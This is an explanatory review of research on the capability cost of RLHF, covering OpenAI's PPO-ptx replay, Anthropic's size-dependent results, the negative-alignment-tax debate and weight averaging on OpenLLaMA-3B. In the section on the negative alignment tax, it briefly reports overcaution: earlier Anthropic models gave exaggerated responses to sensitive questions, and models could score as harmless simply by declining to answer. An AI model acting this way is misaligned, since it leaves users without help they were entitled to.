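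Much of the zero-shot DROP loss, of which PPO-ptx recovered only 15 percent, may come from how the model words its answers. At 175B, supervised fine-tuning alone lowered the zero-shot score from 27.53 to 15.79, close to where PPO-ptx ended. With four sample passages and worked answers in the prompt, the same SFT model scored 35.85, slightly above GPT-3's 35.27. Four passages wouldn't restore a lost ability to read and do arithmetic. More likely, the contractors' example answers had taught the model to reply in sentences, which lowers its F1 score, and the examples in the prompt showed it to give a bare number or name. Pretraining text contains nothing to discourage full sentences, which is probably why replay left the zero-shot score almost unchanged.

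On translation, however, the PPO-ptx model remained 4.6 BLEU points below GPT-3 zero-shot and 3.2 points below it few-shot. The 15 examples in the few-shot prompt closed only part of the gap, so the model either translated a little worse or had acquired a freer style that lowered its BLEU score.

### The smaller models

The next table shows the loss in points for all three model sizes, with plain PPO before each arrow and PPO-ptx after it. A negative number means the model scored higher than GPT-3.

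| Benchmark | Prompt | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | zero-shot | 6.6 → 6.5 | 11.2 → 11.4 | 20.6 → 4.5 |
| SQuADv2 | few-shot | 10.8 → 0.5 | 10.0 → −1.5 | 17.8 → −0.2 |
| DROP | zero-shot | 3.0 → 3.0 | 7.6 → 9.3 | 14.5 → 12.3 |
| DROP | few-shot | 3.8 → 1.5 | 3.0 → 0.7 | 7.5 → 1.9 |
| French to English | zero-shot | 10.8 → 4.9 | 9.8 → 4.6 | 14.8 → 4.6 |
| French to English | few-shot | 9.7 → 3.7 | 5.5 → 1.9 | 13.4 → 3.2 |
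| HellaSwag | zero-shot | 4.2 → −0.3 | 2.7 → −1.7 | 3.8 → −2.6 |
| HellaSwag | few-shot | 2.0 → −0.9 | 0.6 → −1.7 | 3.2 → −2.9 |
| Average of the four | zero-shot | 6.1 → 3.5 | 7.8 → 5.9 | 13.4 → 4.7 |
| Average of the four | few-shot | 6.6 → 1.2 | 4.8 → −0.1 | 10.5 → 0.5 |

At 1.3B and 6B, mixing in pretraining text did not improve scores on the zero-shot reading tests. The 6B model scored lower on DROP with the mix (10.64) than without it (12.34). On zero-shot SQuADv2, both models still scored lower with the mix than a model that declined every question would.

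Ouyang and colleagues wrote, citing their few-shot chart, that the mix mitigates the regressions on all datasets, and this holds for few-shot prompts. Across the four main benchmarks and QuAC, WSC, RTE and SST, plain PPO had lowered 20 of the 24 few-shot scores, and the mix raised all 20. Twelve of the 24 scores ended above GPT-3's. With zero-shot prompts, plain PPO had lowered 17 scores, and the mix raised 14 of them, two by less than a tenth of a point. The other three, the 6B model's scores on SQuADv2, DROP and QuAC, fell further. Ouyang and colleagues called the remaining regressions minimal in the abstract, which is fair for the few-shot averages but not for a 12-point loss on zero-shot DROP. They were more careful in the body of the paper, where they wrote that PPO-ptx still lags behind GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation.

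Mixing in pretraining text also removed most of the link between model size and loss. The 175B model lost the most in only two of the eight benchmark rows, down from seven. Both rows were for DROP, and the few-shot gap was less than half a point. Zero-shot translation losses were almost equal across the three sizes. On zero-shot SQuADv2, where plain PPO had left the 175B model behind the 1.3B model, the 175B model was ahead again. Its lead was 14.4 points, slightly more than before any fine-tuning.

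A change to the training recipe removed most of the largest model's heavy losses, so they were avoidable even when applying RLHF at that size. Each figure comes from one training run, so the small remaining differences are weak evidence of whether the loss left after this change grows or shrinks with model size.

### Replay in later reinforcement learning

Since 2022, many developers have trained models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's output, for example by comparing its final answer to a math problem with the correct one. RLVR doesn't use a model of human preferences, but the risk of forgetting is similar because the training covers a narrow set of tasks.

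*Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a KL penalty computed on the current task doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its broader knowledge. OpenAI's sweep supports the same argument. The paper adds that recent recipes for reasoning models often weaken or drop the penalty to encourage exploration, which could make forgetting worse. It appeared in the 2026 Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

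Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images and text. They trained it for 500 steps on about 70,000 problems involving math, charts and natural images. They also trained other versions on general skills, using one dataset for locating described objects in pictures and another for reading text in images. This replay data consisted of labeled tasks, whereas OpenAI mixed in raw pretraining text.

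Phan and colleagues also proposed RECAP, which adjusts the weight of each training objective by comparing its average loss over the last ten steps with its average over the ten before. Objectives that are still improving or that fluctuate a lot get more weight, and those that have leveled off get less. The table shows four of the nine benchmarks. LISA tests whether a model can find the part of an image that a text refers to, OCRBench v2 tests reading text in images, and the other two mainly test reasoning.

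| Training | LISA | OCRBench v2 | MMMU-Pro | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 65.13 | 39.49 | 25.55 | 26.29 |
| Reasoning problems only | 57.58 | 38.55 | 33.87 | 40.74 |
| Replay, equal weights | 65.18 | 38.06 | 31.91 | 36.07 |
| Replay, equal weights, KL penalty | 65.08 | 39.56 | 29.59 | 33.98 |
| RECAP | 67.24 | 39.72 | 34.15 | 40.83 |

Training on reasoning problems alone lowered the model's LISA score by 7.6 points. Every version with replay kept the score within about half a point of its starting level or raised it. Replay with equal weights reduced the gain in reasoning, but RECAP matched or slightly beat the reasoning-only model on both reasoning tests.

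The forgetting was narrower than the paper suggests. The reasoning-only model fell below its starting point on only two of the nine benchmarks, LISA and OCRBench v2, and by less than a point on OCRBench v2. The replayed material also included a task much like LISA, since both ask the model to locate a described object. The result therefore shows that practicing a skill preserves it. This is a weaker finding than OpenAI's, where random pretraining text protected translation without anyone selecting translation examples. Replay also didn't reliably protect the skills it covered, since the model trained with equal weights scored lower on OCRBench v2 than the model trained without replay.

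RECAP's advantage over equal weights is also somewhat surprising because its adjustments can be so small. Late in training, the reasoning objective's priority score is about 0.3 higher than that of an objective that has leveled off. Under the paper's formula and settings, this makes the reasoning objective's weight only about 6 percent larger, yet RECAP scored 4.8 points higher than equal weights on MathVerse. The larger adjustments early in training may explain part of the gap. Chance may also explain some of it, since the paper gives a single score per method without error bars.

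Phan and colleagues tested a KL penalty in only one model, which also used replay. Compared with replay alone, adding the penalty left the LISA score unchanged, raised the OCRBench v2 score by 1.5 points, and lowered both reasoning scores by about two points. OpenAI's sweep remains the more direct test of whether a penalty can substitute for replay.

Other research suggests that distance on the training task matters more than this argument implies. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and its starting model, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much the fine-tuned model forgets. The relationship was the same for supervised training and reinforcement learning. If it holds generally, a KL penalty should also reduce forgetting on other tasks. That is consistent with part of OpenAI's result, because a penalty can reduce forgetting simply by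 making the model learn less. The runs at β = 2 are harder to explain. The penalty should have kept the model very close to GPT-3 on customers' prompts, but the reading scores still didn't fully recover. The relationship may hold on average across training runs without holding for each ability.

Reinforcement learning may also need replay less than supervised training does. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compares the two, using RLVR for the reinforcement learning, and measures forgetting as the average drop on tasks outside the training target. According to Nathan Lambert's summary in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), reinforcement learning led to equal or larger gains on the target tasks and substantially less forgetting. The paper attributes this to the model training on its own output. But PPO also trains the model on its own output, and InstructGPT's losses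 were still large.

### What developers replay now

OpenAI had GPT-3's pretraining data and could mix it in, but many researchers start from a model whose pretraining data they can't get. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) kept the extra term from PPO-ptx, under the same name, but computed it on the supervised fine-tuning examples because the original pretraining data was unavailable. Computed this way, the term trains the model further on the assistant behavior it has just learned, and would preserve French translation only if the examples included some.

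Other recent methods differ more from OpenAI's version. Phan and colleagues list several that combine reinforcement learning with supervised examples or with rewards from several fields. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, a 2026 paper on RLVR, describes a method that revisits training prompts the model had mastered but has begun to fail. This protects what the model learned in reinforcement learning rather than in pretraining. According to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), Jupiter-N's developers built their model on Nemotron 3 Super and mixed some of Nemotron's published post-training data into their own fine-tuning, along with text generated by the unmodified Nemotron model.

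OpenAI replayed raw pretraining text during reinforcement learning in 2022, but none of these recipes does. They are a small sample and don't show what the largest AI companies do. Technical reports may also give little detail. Xiaomi, for example, hasn't disclosed how it sampled or weighted the rewards it used to train MiMo-VL-7B-RL. Phan and colleagues suspected that this mixture of rewards was why the model stayed close to its pre-reinforcement-learning scores in their comparison of open reasoning models.

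*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining text during supervised fine-tuning still greatly reduces forgetting, both in base models and in models that already follow instructions. Lowering the learning rate also limits forgetting, but training then takes many more steps. With replay, developers could keep the learning rate high without much forgetting. The paper also suggests that developers without access to the original data could replay text generated by the model itself, since a language model can produce text that resembles what it trained on.

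## Anthropic's 2022 result: RLHF hurt small models and helped large ones

Anthropic's two largest models scored higher on most of its benchmarks after RLHF, even though Anthropic mixed no pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. Anthropic called this kind of gain an "alignment bonus." Its smaller models scored lower after RLHF, so the trend with size was the opposite of the one in OpenAI's table. On average, the large models' gains disappear when the prompt includes worked examples.

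### The same pattern from a prompt alone

Anthropic first saw a trend like this without any reinforcement learning. In December 2021, Askell and colleagues described seven language models with 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each had trained on 400 billion tokens, about a tenth of them Python code. To make a model behave like an assistant, the researchers put a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations in front of each request. The assistant in these conversations is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt ad hoc, before the team had built any tests.

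Askell and colleagues then checked whether the prompt made the models worse at programming, using two collections of small Python problems, HumanEval and QuixBugs. The model receives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and has to write the rest. For these tests, they used versions of the models with extra training on 100 billion tokens of Python. With the prompt, the smaller models did significantly worse, while the 13B and 52B models did noticeably better.

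A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so the smaller models can't have lost their ability to program. Askell and colleagues presumed that the prompt confused them. When the researchers added the prompt, they also turned the problem into a dialogue in which the assistant claims to have already tested the code, which could have confused a small model too. Either way, putting a model in the role of an assistant can by itself lower a small model's benchmark score and raise a large one's.

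A prompt of this length is expensive to use. The model has to process it with every request, and it takes up part of the limited amount of text that the model can handle at once. Askell and colleagues therefore trained the prompt's effect into the models, a method they called context distillation. It minimizes

KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X) ),

where C is the prompt, X is a passage of text, p₀ is the original model and p is the model in training. The loss reaches zero when the trained model predicts every token without the prompt exactly as the original model does with it.

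The researchers put the prompt before many passages, half from general pretraining data and half from Stack Exchange questions and answers. At each token, they stored the 52B model's 50 most probable next tokens and their probabilities. They then removed the prompt and trained models of every size to reproduce those probabilities. The smaller models therefore learned from a much larger model as well as from the prompt.

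Context distillation is meant to make a model behave as it would with the prompt in its context, which is different from fine-tuning on the prompt itself. A model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt will predict 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list won't start a new text with 64, though it will quickly pick up the counting once a list begins.

On Lambada, the prompt and context distillation caused similar slight losses, and neither loss depended significantly on model size. The evidence from 2021 was therefore mixed, since the effect on programming clearly did depend on size. Askell and colleagues also warned that more intensive alignment training might reduce capabilities even where prompting barely did.

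### Anthropic's RLHF recipe

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF, a more intensive method, to the same range of model sizes. They collected separate data on helpfulness and harmlessness from crowdworkers, who held open-ended conversations with a language model, almost always one with 52 billion parameters, and saw two possible replies at every turn. For helpfulness, the crowdworkers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the better reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the worse one. Most of the paper's results use 96,000 comparisons about helpfulness and 44,000 about harmlessness.

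From these comparisons, Anthropic trained preference models at all seven sizes, with scores on the same log-odds scale as those of OpenAI's reward model.

Anthropic started reinforcement learning from context-distilled models, without any supervised fine-tuning on human-written example answers. Bai and colleagues considered context distillation much closer to simple prompting than to a supervised stage. They then trained the models with PPO on 137,000 prompts from the crowdworkers' conversations and 369,000 that a large language model had written in imitation of human ones, compared with the roughly 31,000 prompts OpenAI had used.

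Bai and colleagues used a very weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, a twentieth of OpenAI's. They reported that the divergence from the starting model was typically below 100, so the penalty came to less than 0.1 points of reward. With a difference of 0.1 points, people would prefer the higher-scoring reply about 52.5 percent of the time. At OpenAI's setting, a divergence of 100 would subtract two points, and a difference that large corresponds to a preference rate of 88 percent. Bai and colleagues thought their penalty might be wholly unnecessary. Something other than a strong penalty or replay must therefore have kept the large models' scores from falling.

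The size of the preference model may matter more. In separate experiments, Bai and colleagues trained models of every size against a 52B preference model, and others against preference models of their own size. The runs with smaller preference models eventually scored poorly on the 52B one. The paper doesn't specify which setup produced the models in its benchmark charts. If each model trained against a preference model of its own size, the smallest one's preference model had only 13 million parameters, and some of its capability losses could come from a poor reward signal.

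### Benchmark results by size

Bai and colleagues compared the RLHF models with plain language models on seven benchmarks and plotted the average accuracy at each model size. In zero-shot testing, RLHF lowered the average for small models and raised it for the 13B and 52B models. In few-shot testing, the 13B and 52B models scored about the same with and without RLHF. The paper doesn't give exact figures for these scores.

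The table lists the seven benchmarks. The last column shows whether RLHF raised the zero-shot scores of the 13B and 52B models.

| Benchmark | Task | Answer options in the prompt | Higher after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions on many subjects | yes | yes |
| ARC-Easy | school science questions | yes | yes |
| ARC-Challenge | harder school science questions | yes | yes |
| OpenBookQA | elementary science questions | yes | yes |
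| HellaSwag | choosing a plausible continuation | no | yes |
| Lambada | predicting the last word of a passage | no | yes |
| TriviaQA | trivia questions | no | no |

TriviaQA is the exception, and it probably depends more directly on recalling facts than any of the other tests. In one sample question, the model must name the musical that featured the song "The Street Where You Live," with no options to choose from. The large models may have forgotten some facts, or RLHF may have made them less likely to give the kind of bare answer the test requires.

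Bai and colleagues described a problem that could produce the second effect. RLHF makes a model's output less varied, so every valid answer on a rigidly formatted test may be improbable. They had this problem when trying to measure gender bias. The RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the other models to complete a sentence such as "The CEO was a" with a gendered word, so the measurements were mostly noise.

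An average over seven tests can hide an exception like TriviaQA. If six scores rise by two points and the seventh falls by five, the average still rises by one. This average also gives a lot of weight to multiple-choice questions about basic science, which make up three of the seven tests (OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets).

Four of the seven tests print the answer options in the prompt. Bai and colleagues found that this format tends to help large models and hurt small ones, which can make scores seem to jump at a certain size. A small base model that can't use the options will score close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so RLHF can't lower its score much. A large base model may have learned the science but handle the format imperfectly, so RLHF could raise its score without adding any scientific knowledge. The format could therefore account for part of the gain at 13B and 52B,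 but not all of it, because the large models also improved on HellaSwag and Lambada, which don't list answer options.

The paper's abstract states that the training improves performance on almost all language evaluations. Only the main text limits this claim to large models and zero-shot prompts. It also calls the small models' alignment taxes "severe."

### Better instruction following or more knowledge

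The few-shot results suggest that RLHF mainly taught the large models to follow prompts, and worked examples have much the same effect. If RLHF had added knowledge, the models with RLHF should have kept their lead over those without it when both were given examples. On sentiment classification, RLHF similarly raised the zero-shot scores of OpenAI's two smaller models a great deal but lowered their few-shot scores.

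Bai and colleagues reasoned that a truly helpful model should do as well from an instruction alone as an unaligned model does with examples in its prompt, but they wrote that their models were very far from this level. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, RLHF closed a bit less than half of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot performance.

In the few-shot tests, RLHF didn't lower the average score at 13B and 52B, even though the base models had examples to help them and Anthropic had done little to prevent forgetting. The paper's evidence that the alignment tax on these tests was small for large models is therefore stronger than its evidence that RLHF made them more capable.

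RLHF did make models worse at predicting the text of answers on the programming website Stack Overflow. Bai and colleagues tested models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters and found that the RLHF models predicted both popular and unpopular answers less well than language models with extra Python training. However, the RLHF models gave popular answers a larger advantage in probability over unpopular ones.

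The researchers attributed the worse predictions to the change of objective, since RLHF rewards good replies rather than accurate predictions of text. A model can evidently get worse at its pretraining task while scoring higher on multiple-choice tests.

### RLHF on models trained to write code

Anthropic also tested whether RLHF on ordinary conversation would damage programming ability. Bai and colleagues applied their standard RLHF training to language models that had extra training on Python. Neither the human comparisons nor the prompts contained a significant amount of code. They then tested the models on HumanEval, which runs the functions a model writes to check whether they work. With one attempt per problem, RLHF generally lowered the success rate of the smaller models and raised that of the larger ones.

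RLHF makes a model's attempts more alike, so the model might succeed more often on its first try but no longer find solutions that the original model occasionally found. Bai and colleagues checked for this at 52B by counting a problem as solved if any of up to 100 attempts worked. They tried ten combinations of output randomness settings and compared each model's best results. The RLHF model did better than the original at every number of attempts.

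However, the gains were modest, and the Python model did slightly better with the assistant prompt, which included a couple of coding examples, than with RLHF. A prompt can't give a model programming knowledge beyond what the prompt contains, so the smaller gain from RLHF doesn't require new programming knowledge either. Buggy code in a prompt typically makes a model's own code worse, and the RLHF models did no better in this case than the models they started from.

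The result closely resembles the one from 2021. Small code models got worse and large ones got better, whether Anthropic trained them with RLHF or only gave them the prompt. Some of the small models' loss under RLHF may therefore come from difficulty acting as an assistant rather than from forgetting, although RLHF changes the parameters and could have caused both.

Bai and colleagues also wrote that alignment training can be combined with summarization without any degradation, but their evidence for this is weaker. They trained preference models on a mixture of their own comparisons between assistant replies and comparisons between summaries, and the large ones judged both kinds as well as models trained on one kind alone. Preference models judge summaries rather than write them, so this result doesn't show that an assistant writes summaries as well after RLHF as it did before.

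### The boundary at about 10 billion parameters

Bai and colleagues wrote that RLHF imposes an alignment tax on models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. Their closest models had 2.7 billion and 13 billion parameters, so the change from loss to gain could happen anywhere in that nearly fivefold range. In the code experiment, the range is about sixteenfold, from 810 million to 13 billion, because the researchers left out the 2.7B code model, which they couldn't train stably.

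Anthropic also trained the large models for longer than the small ones, because the large models' training was more robust, so the two groups differed in more than size. Longer training would normally cause more forgetting, which makes the large models' results more impressive. But it also gave them more practice at following instructions, which could have raised their zero-shot scores.

The preference data also favored the large models, because nearly all of the replies that crowdworkers compared came from 52B models. The preference models were therefore trained on few replies like those of a small model and may have scored such replies less reliably. Bai and colleagues raised this as a possible caveat to the benchmark results. RLHF still improved crowdworkers' ratings of models less than a fiftieth of that size, so it could make a small model a better assistant while lowering its benchmark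 scores.

Bai and colleagues also expected that larger models' lower tendency to forget partly explained their results. They warned that studying only small models could lead researchers to wrong conclusions about large ones. For example, a company that had tested RLHF only up to 2.7 billion parameters might have concluded that RLHF damages language models in general. Anthropic's results may likewise not hold above 52 billion parameters, where it had no data and OpenAI's 175B model lost more capability than its smaller ones.

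### The case for a negative alignment tax

Anthropic's result later became evidence for the claim that the alignment tax could be negative, meaning that the same technique makes an AI system both safer and more capable. People who worry about alignment taxes have often treated a tax of zero as the best possible case. Judd Rosenblatt, chief executive of AE Studio, defended the possibility of a negative tax in an online discussion in September 2024.

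The argument starts from the same competitive pressure that made OpenAI worry about a tax. If a safety measure also improves the product, even a company with no interest in safety will adopt it. RLHF is the usual example. It made large models less toxic, and Anthropic's benchmark results suggest that it didn't make them less capable. Developers adopted it widely because it made their models more useful.

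Rosenblatt extended the argument beyond RLHF, suspecting that an AI could have a negative alignment tax if its designers made the interests of others part of its own goals, because many important social skills may depend on such a design. Unlike the claim about RLHF, which researchers can test, this is a conjecture about future systems.

Critics reply that the argument from RLHF combines two kinds of training that should be counted separately. Helpfulness training teaches a model to do what users want, which improves the product, so a company would do it even if it cared nothing about safety. Harmlessness training teaches the model to refuse some requests, and users often complain about refusals. If the people giving feedback had rewarded only helpfulness, the model would probably have been at least as capable. By this accounting, harmlessness training has an alignment tax, and RLHF as a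 whole shows a bonus only because the benefit of helpfulness training is larger than that tax.

Anthropic's findings give some support to counting them separately. Preference models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. When crowdworkers judged helpfulness alone, they preferred models trained only to be helpful over models trained for both goals. Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's models gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues wrote that this greatly limited the models' usefulness. Tests of science and trivia wouldn't detect this kind of loss.

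Some of the conflict came from how Anthropic collected its data. In the harmlessness conversations, crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply, so the models learned what to avoid but rarely how to respond well to a harmful request. A model could earn a high harmlessness score just by declining to answer. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning, and planned to have crowdworkers pick the best reply in future.

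The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness also seems to weaken as models grow. In one experiment with preference models, Bai and colleagues increased the weight on harmlessness tenfold. Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons fell by 7.4 percent in the 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5 percent in the 52-billion-parameter model. Harmlessness training might therefore reduce helpfulness less in larger models, although this experiment measured how well models judge replies, not how well they write them.

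Critics also question the comparison with the base model. They argue that if a company could have gained more capability by spending the same money on something else, choosing RLHF still sacrifices capability. Defenders answer that some alignment techniques may be the cheapest way to gain certain abilities.

Anthropic's benchmark charts can't separate the effects of helpfulness and harmlessness training, because the RLHF models in them were trained for both. To separate them, researchers would need to score three models of each size: the base model, one trained only for helpfulness, and one trained for both. The change in score from the first to the second would give the effect of helpfulness training, and the change from the second to the third would give the effect of adding harmlessness training. The tests would also have to include ordinary requests that an overcautious model might refuse.

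## A replication on OpenLLaMA-3B, and averaging weights as a repair

OpenAI and Anthropic ran their 2022 experiments on private models, so outsiders couldn't repeat them or try other repairs. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, ran a similar test on OpenLLaMA-3B, a public model with 3 billion parameters, and released their code. RLHF sharply lowered the model's translation and reading scores but barely changed its common-sense scores. The researchers then compared about ten ways of limiting the damage. Averaging the model's parameters (its weights) from before and after RLHF worked best and was one of the simplest methods.

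### The open experiment

Lin and colleagues chose OpenLLaMA-3B because it takes less compute to train than a 7B model and because its pretraining data was public, which let them test replay. They first fine-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. For RLHF they used Anthropic's comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. Most of their tests for capability loss resemble OpenAI's.

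| Group | Tests | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | SQuAD, DROP | F1 |
| Common sense | ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, RACE, PIQA | accuracy |
| Translation | French to English, WMT 2014 | BLEU |

The common-sense group is mixed. It includes ARC's science questions, RACE's questions from reading exams, and PIQA's questions about everyday physical tasks, such as whether to pour boiled butter onto a plate or into a jar.

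Lin and colleagues measured the loss relative to the supervised fine-tuned model, whereas OpenAI measured it relative to GPT-3. Lin and colleagues' figures therefore exclude any damage from supervised fine-tuning and show only the effect of preference training.

Most of the experiments used rejection sampling fine-tuning (RSF). In each round, the model writes 32 replies to each of 2,048 prompts, and a reward model picks the best reply to each. The model then trains on these 2,048 replies as if people had written them. A full run has ten rounds.

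The researchers also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the human comparisons without a reward model. For a preferred reply a and a rejected reply b, it minimizes

−log σ( η × [ log( π(a) ÷ π₀(a) ) − log( π(b) ÷ π₀(b) ) ] ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and σ converts log odds into a probability. Suppose training raises the log probability of the preferred reply by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5. At η = 0.1, the main setting here, the expression inside σ is 1, so the model in effect gives the preferred reply a 73 percent chance of winning.

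The third algorithm, PPO, was unstable. With a KL coefficient below 0.05, the model collapsed before reaching its best reward, and it would suddenly refuse to answer or break off mid-sentence. OpenAI had used a coefficient of 0.02 and Anthropic 0.001. Lin and colleagues ran their final PPO settings with three random seeds and kept the best models, so their PPO results don't show how a typical run turns out.

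### Losses as the reward rises

Over the ten rounds of RSF, the average reward rose from about 5 to nearly 7. If these scores are on the usual log-odds scale, a gain of two points means people would prefer the later reply about 88 percent of the time. The paper plots the benchmark scores but doesn't list the numbers, so the values below are estimates from the range of its charts.

| Group | Before RSF | After RSF |
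|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (F1) | 17 | 11 |
| Common sense (% correct) | 54 to 55 | 54 to 55 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 30 | 5 |

Reading and translation scores fell throughout training as the reward rose. Common sense scores rose at first and then fell, but they stayed within a range of about one percentage point. Tests with a few thousand questions have a sampling error of more than half a point, so that rise and fall could be partly noise.

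The translation loss is more than twice the roughly 10 BLEU points that OpenAI's 1.3B and 6B models lost under plain PPO with zero-shot prompts. Free phrasing can't explain a score as low as about 5. The model had probably stopped translating many of the sentences and was doing something else, such as commenting on them.

An earlier study from the same project suggests why translation suffered most. In *Speciality vs Generality*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Galactica-1.3B, a language model for science, on multiple-choice medical questions. Its performance fell most on the tasks that least resembled those questions. French sentences likewise have little in common with the conversations in Anthropic's preference data.

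The reading scores are harder to interpret because they were low even before RLHF. The paper cites the version of SQuAD in which about half the questions have no answer. If the reading score is a plain average of SQuAD and DROP, a program that declined every question would get about 25, which is more than OpenLLaMA-3B scored before RLHF. The model was evidently losing many points for the form of its answers, and some of the decline after RLHF may have the same cause.

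DPO did less damage. Its charts, which also include averaged models, range from about 15 to 18 F1 on reading and from 22 to 32 BLEU on translation, so the DPO model can't have lost much more than 3 points of F1 and 10 of BLEU. But its reward reached only about 6.5, and at equal reward, RSF kept higher benchmark scores. Lin and colleagues warned that this comparison is unfair to DPO because it doesn't optimize the reward directly.

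### Comparing repairs at equal reward

A repair can reduce forgetting just by making the model learn less, as a strong KL penalty does. Benchmark scores after a repair are therefore hard to interpret without the reward.

Lin and colleagues plotted each model with reward on the horizontal axis and benchmark score on the vertical. Most methods have a setting that controls their strength, and varying it traces a curve from models with little reward gain and little forgetting to models with a lot of both. One method is better than another if its curve lies higher, because it keeps more ability at the same reward.

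Suppose one repair gives a reward of 6.5 and a reading score of 14, and another gives 6.0 and 15. Neither is clearly better, because each scores higher on one measure. A third repair that gives 6.5 and 16 beats both. The models that no other model beats in this way form a Pareto front.

The researchers tested these alternatives to averaging:

| Method | How it limits forgetting | Settings |
|---|---|---|
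| Early stopping | ends training sooner | after 2, 4, 6 or 8 rounds |
| L1 penalty | penalizes the absolute size of weight changes | 0.04 to 1 |
| L2 penalty | penalizes the squared size of weight changes | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| LoRA | allows only low-rank weight changes | rank 16 to 512 |
| Knowledge distillation | penalizes outputs that differ from the starting model's | 0.00001 to 0.1 |
| Moving average | averages weights over the course of training | – |
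| Grafting | keeps only a selected part of the weight changes | – |
| Replay | mixes in pretraining text | 0.25 to 4 times the RLHF data |
| KL penalty (PPO only) | lowers the reward for improbable replies | 0.05 to 0.2 |

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to them. For a weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a rank of 16 leaves 32,000 numbers to train instead of a million. Lin and colleagues had to use a rank of 512 to reach a reasonable reward when they applied LoRA to only one of the two main kinds of layer.

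All of the methods that need no pretraining data reduced the capability losses, but they also lowered reward somewhat. At a given reward, weight averaging preserved more ability than nearly all the others. Raising the KL penalty in PPO recovered some of the lost ability, but averaging kept much more at the same reward. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that a stronger penalty is a poor repair.

Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension and worse on common sense and translation. That is a surprisingly weak result for the method behind PPO-ptx. Lin and colleagues suggested that the replayed text was too small a sample of the pretraining data to cover every ability. They put its share at about 0.03 percent, but their own token counts give 0.13 percent (four times 400 million tokens, out of 1.2 trillion).

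Sample size alone is a doubtful explanation, because OpenAI also replayed only a small part of GPT-3's pretraining data and still recovered more than half of the zero-shot translation loss at 1.3B. The two recipes also differed in strength. OpenAI tuned the weight on its pretraining gradient, while Lin and colleagues varied only the amount of text and stopped at four times the RLHF data. Stronger replay might have moved the curve, but it would have taken more compute, since a ratio of four already means processing five times as much text.

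### How weight averaging works

Averaging takes the two finished models and computes, for each weight,

θ = α × θ(after) + (1 − α) × θ(before),

where θ(before) is the weight before RLHF, θ(after) is the same weight after it, and α is the share taken from the RLHF model. Suppose a weight was 0.40 before RLHF and 0.60 after. At α = 0.8 the averaged weight is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.56. At α = 0.5 it is 0.50.

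The averaged model is the same size as each of the two originals, so it takes no more compute to run. It also needs no further training, so a developer can quickly compute several versions with different values of α and pick one after testing them, whereas changing a KL penalty requires a new training run. Lin and colleagues averaged the linear layers, which hold most of the weights in this kind of network.

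They recommended α = 0.2, which they reported reduces the loss without hurting the reward. They almost certainly meant 20 percent pre-RLHF weights and 80 percent post-RLHF weights, although the formula above gives the reverse. In their charts, models with α between 0.2 and 0.4 have rewards of 6.6 to 7.0, close to the maximum, while a mostly pre-RLHF model should be much nearer to 5. The 2023 study also defined α as the share of the pre-RLHF model.

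### Different shares for different layers

OpenLLaMA-3B has 26 layers. Lin and colleagues divided them into an input part (layers 1 to 8), a middle part (9 to 17) and an output part (18 to 26), then averaged the weights of one part at a time, leaving the other two as they were after RLHF. Averaging the input part raised both the reading score and the reward, an improvement they called "magical." The same happened in the models trained with DPO and PPO.

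They therefore developed heterogeneous model averaging, which sets the RLHF model's share of the weights separately for each part of the network. In their illustration, that share is 30 percent in the input layers, 50 percent in the middle layers and 70 percent in the output layers. The method keeps the average share fixed and searches for the combination with the highest reward.

Searching for the highest reward directly would require another round of reinforcement learning, so the researchers instead had the RLHF model write replies, drew about 2,000 from the 5,000 with the highest rewards, and chose the shares that made those replies most probable. Because the RLHF model wrote the replies, this procedure would favor taking everything from that model if the average share were not fixed. With the average fixed, the search determines where in the network the old weights can be restored with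 the least loss of reward.

The separate shares gave consistently better curves than a single share, with both RSF and DPO. Dividing the network into six or nine parts instead of three raised the reward but lowered reading scores. The resulting curve was slightly worse, though still above that of plain averaging. The researchers attributed this to overfitting.

The method needs no examples of the abilities it is meant to protect. Lin and colleagues compared it with AdaMerging, which tunes a share for every layer on labeled data from a chosen task. When they tuned AdaMerging on reading comprehension, it did little to protect common sense. This is a serious weakness in a repair for RLHF, because nobody has a training set for everything a language model can do.

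### Why averaging might help

Lin and colleagues explained their results with a simplified mathematical model of two classifiers. Each one relies on n features of its input, and each feature is unreliable with probability p. The two have n₀ features in common. If they perform similar tasks, the accuracy of each classifier alone is

F( (1 − p) × √n ),

and the accuracy of the averaged classifier is

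F( (1 − p) × √2 × n ÷ √(n + n₀) ),

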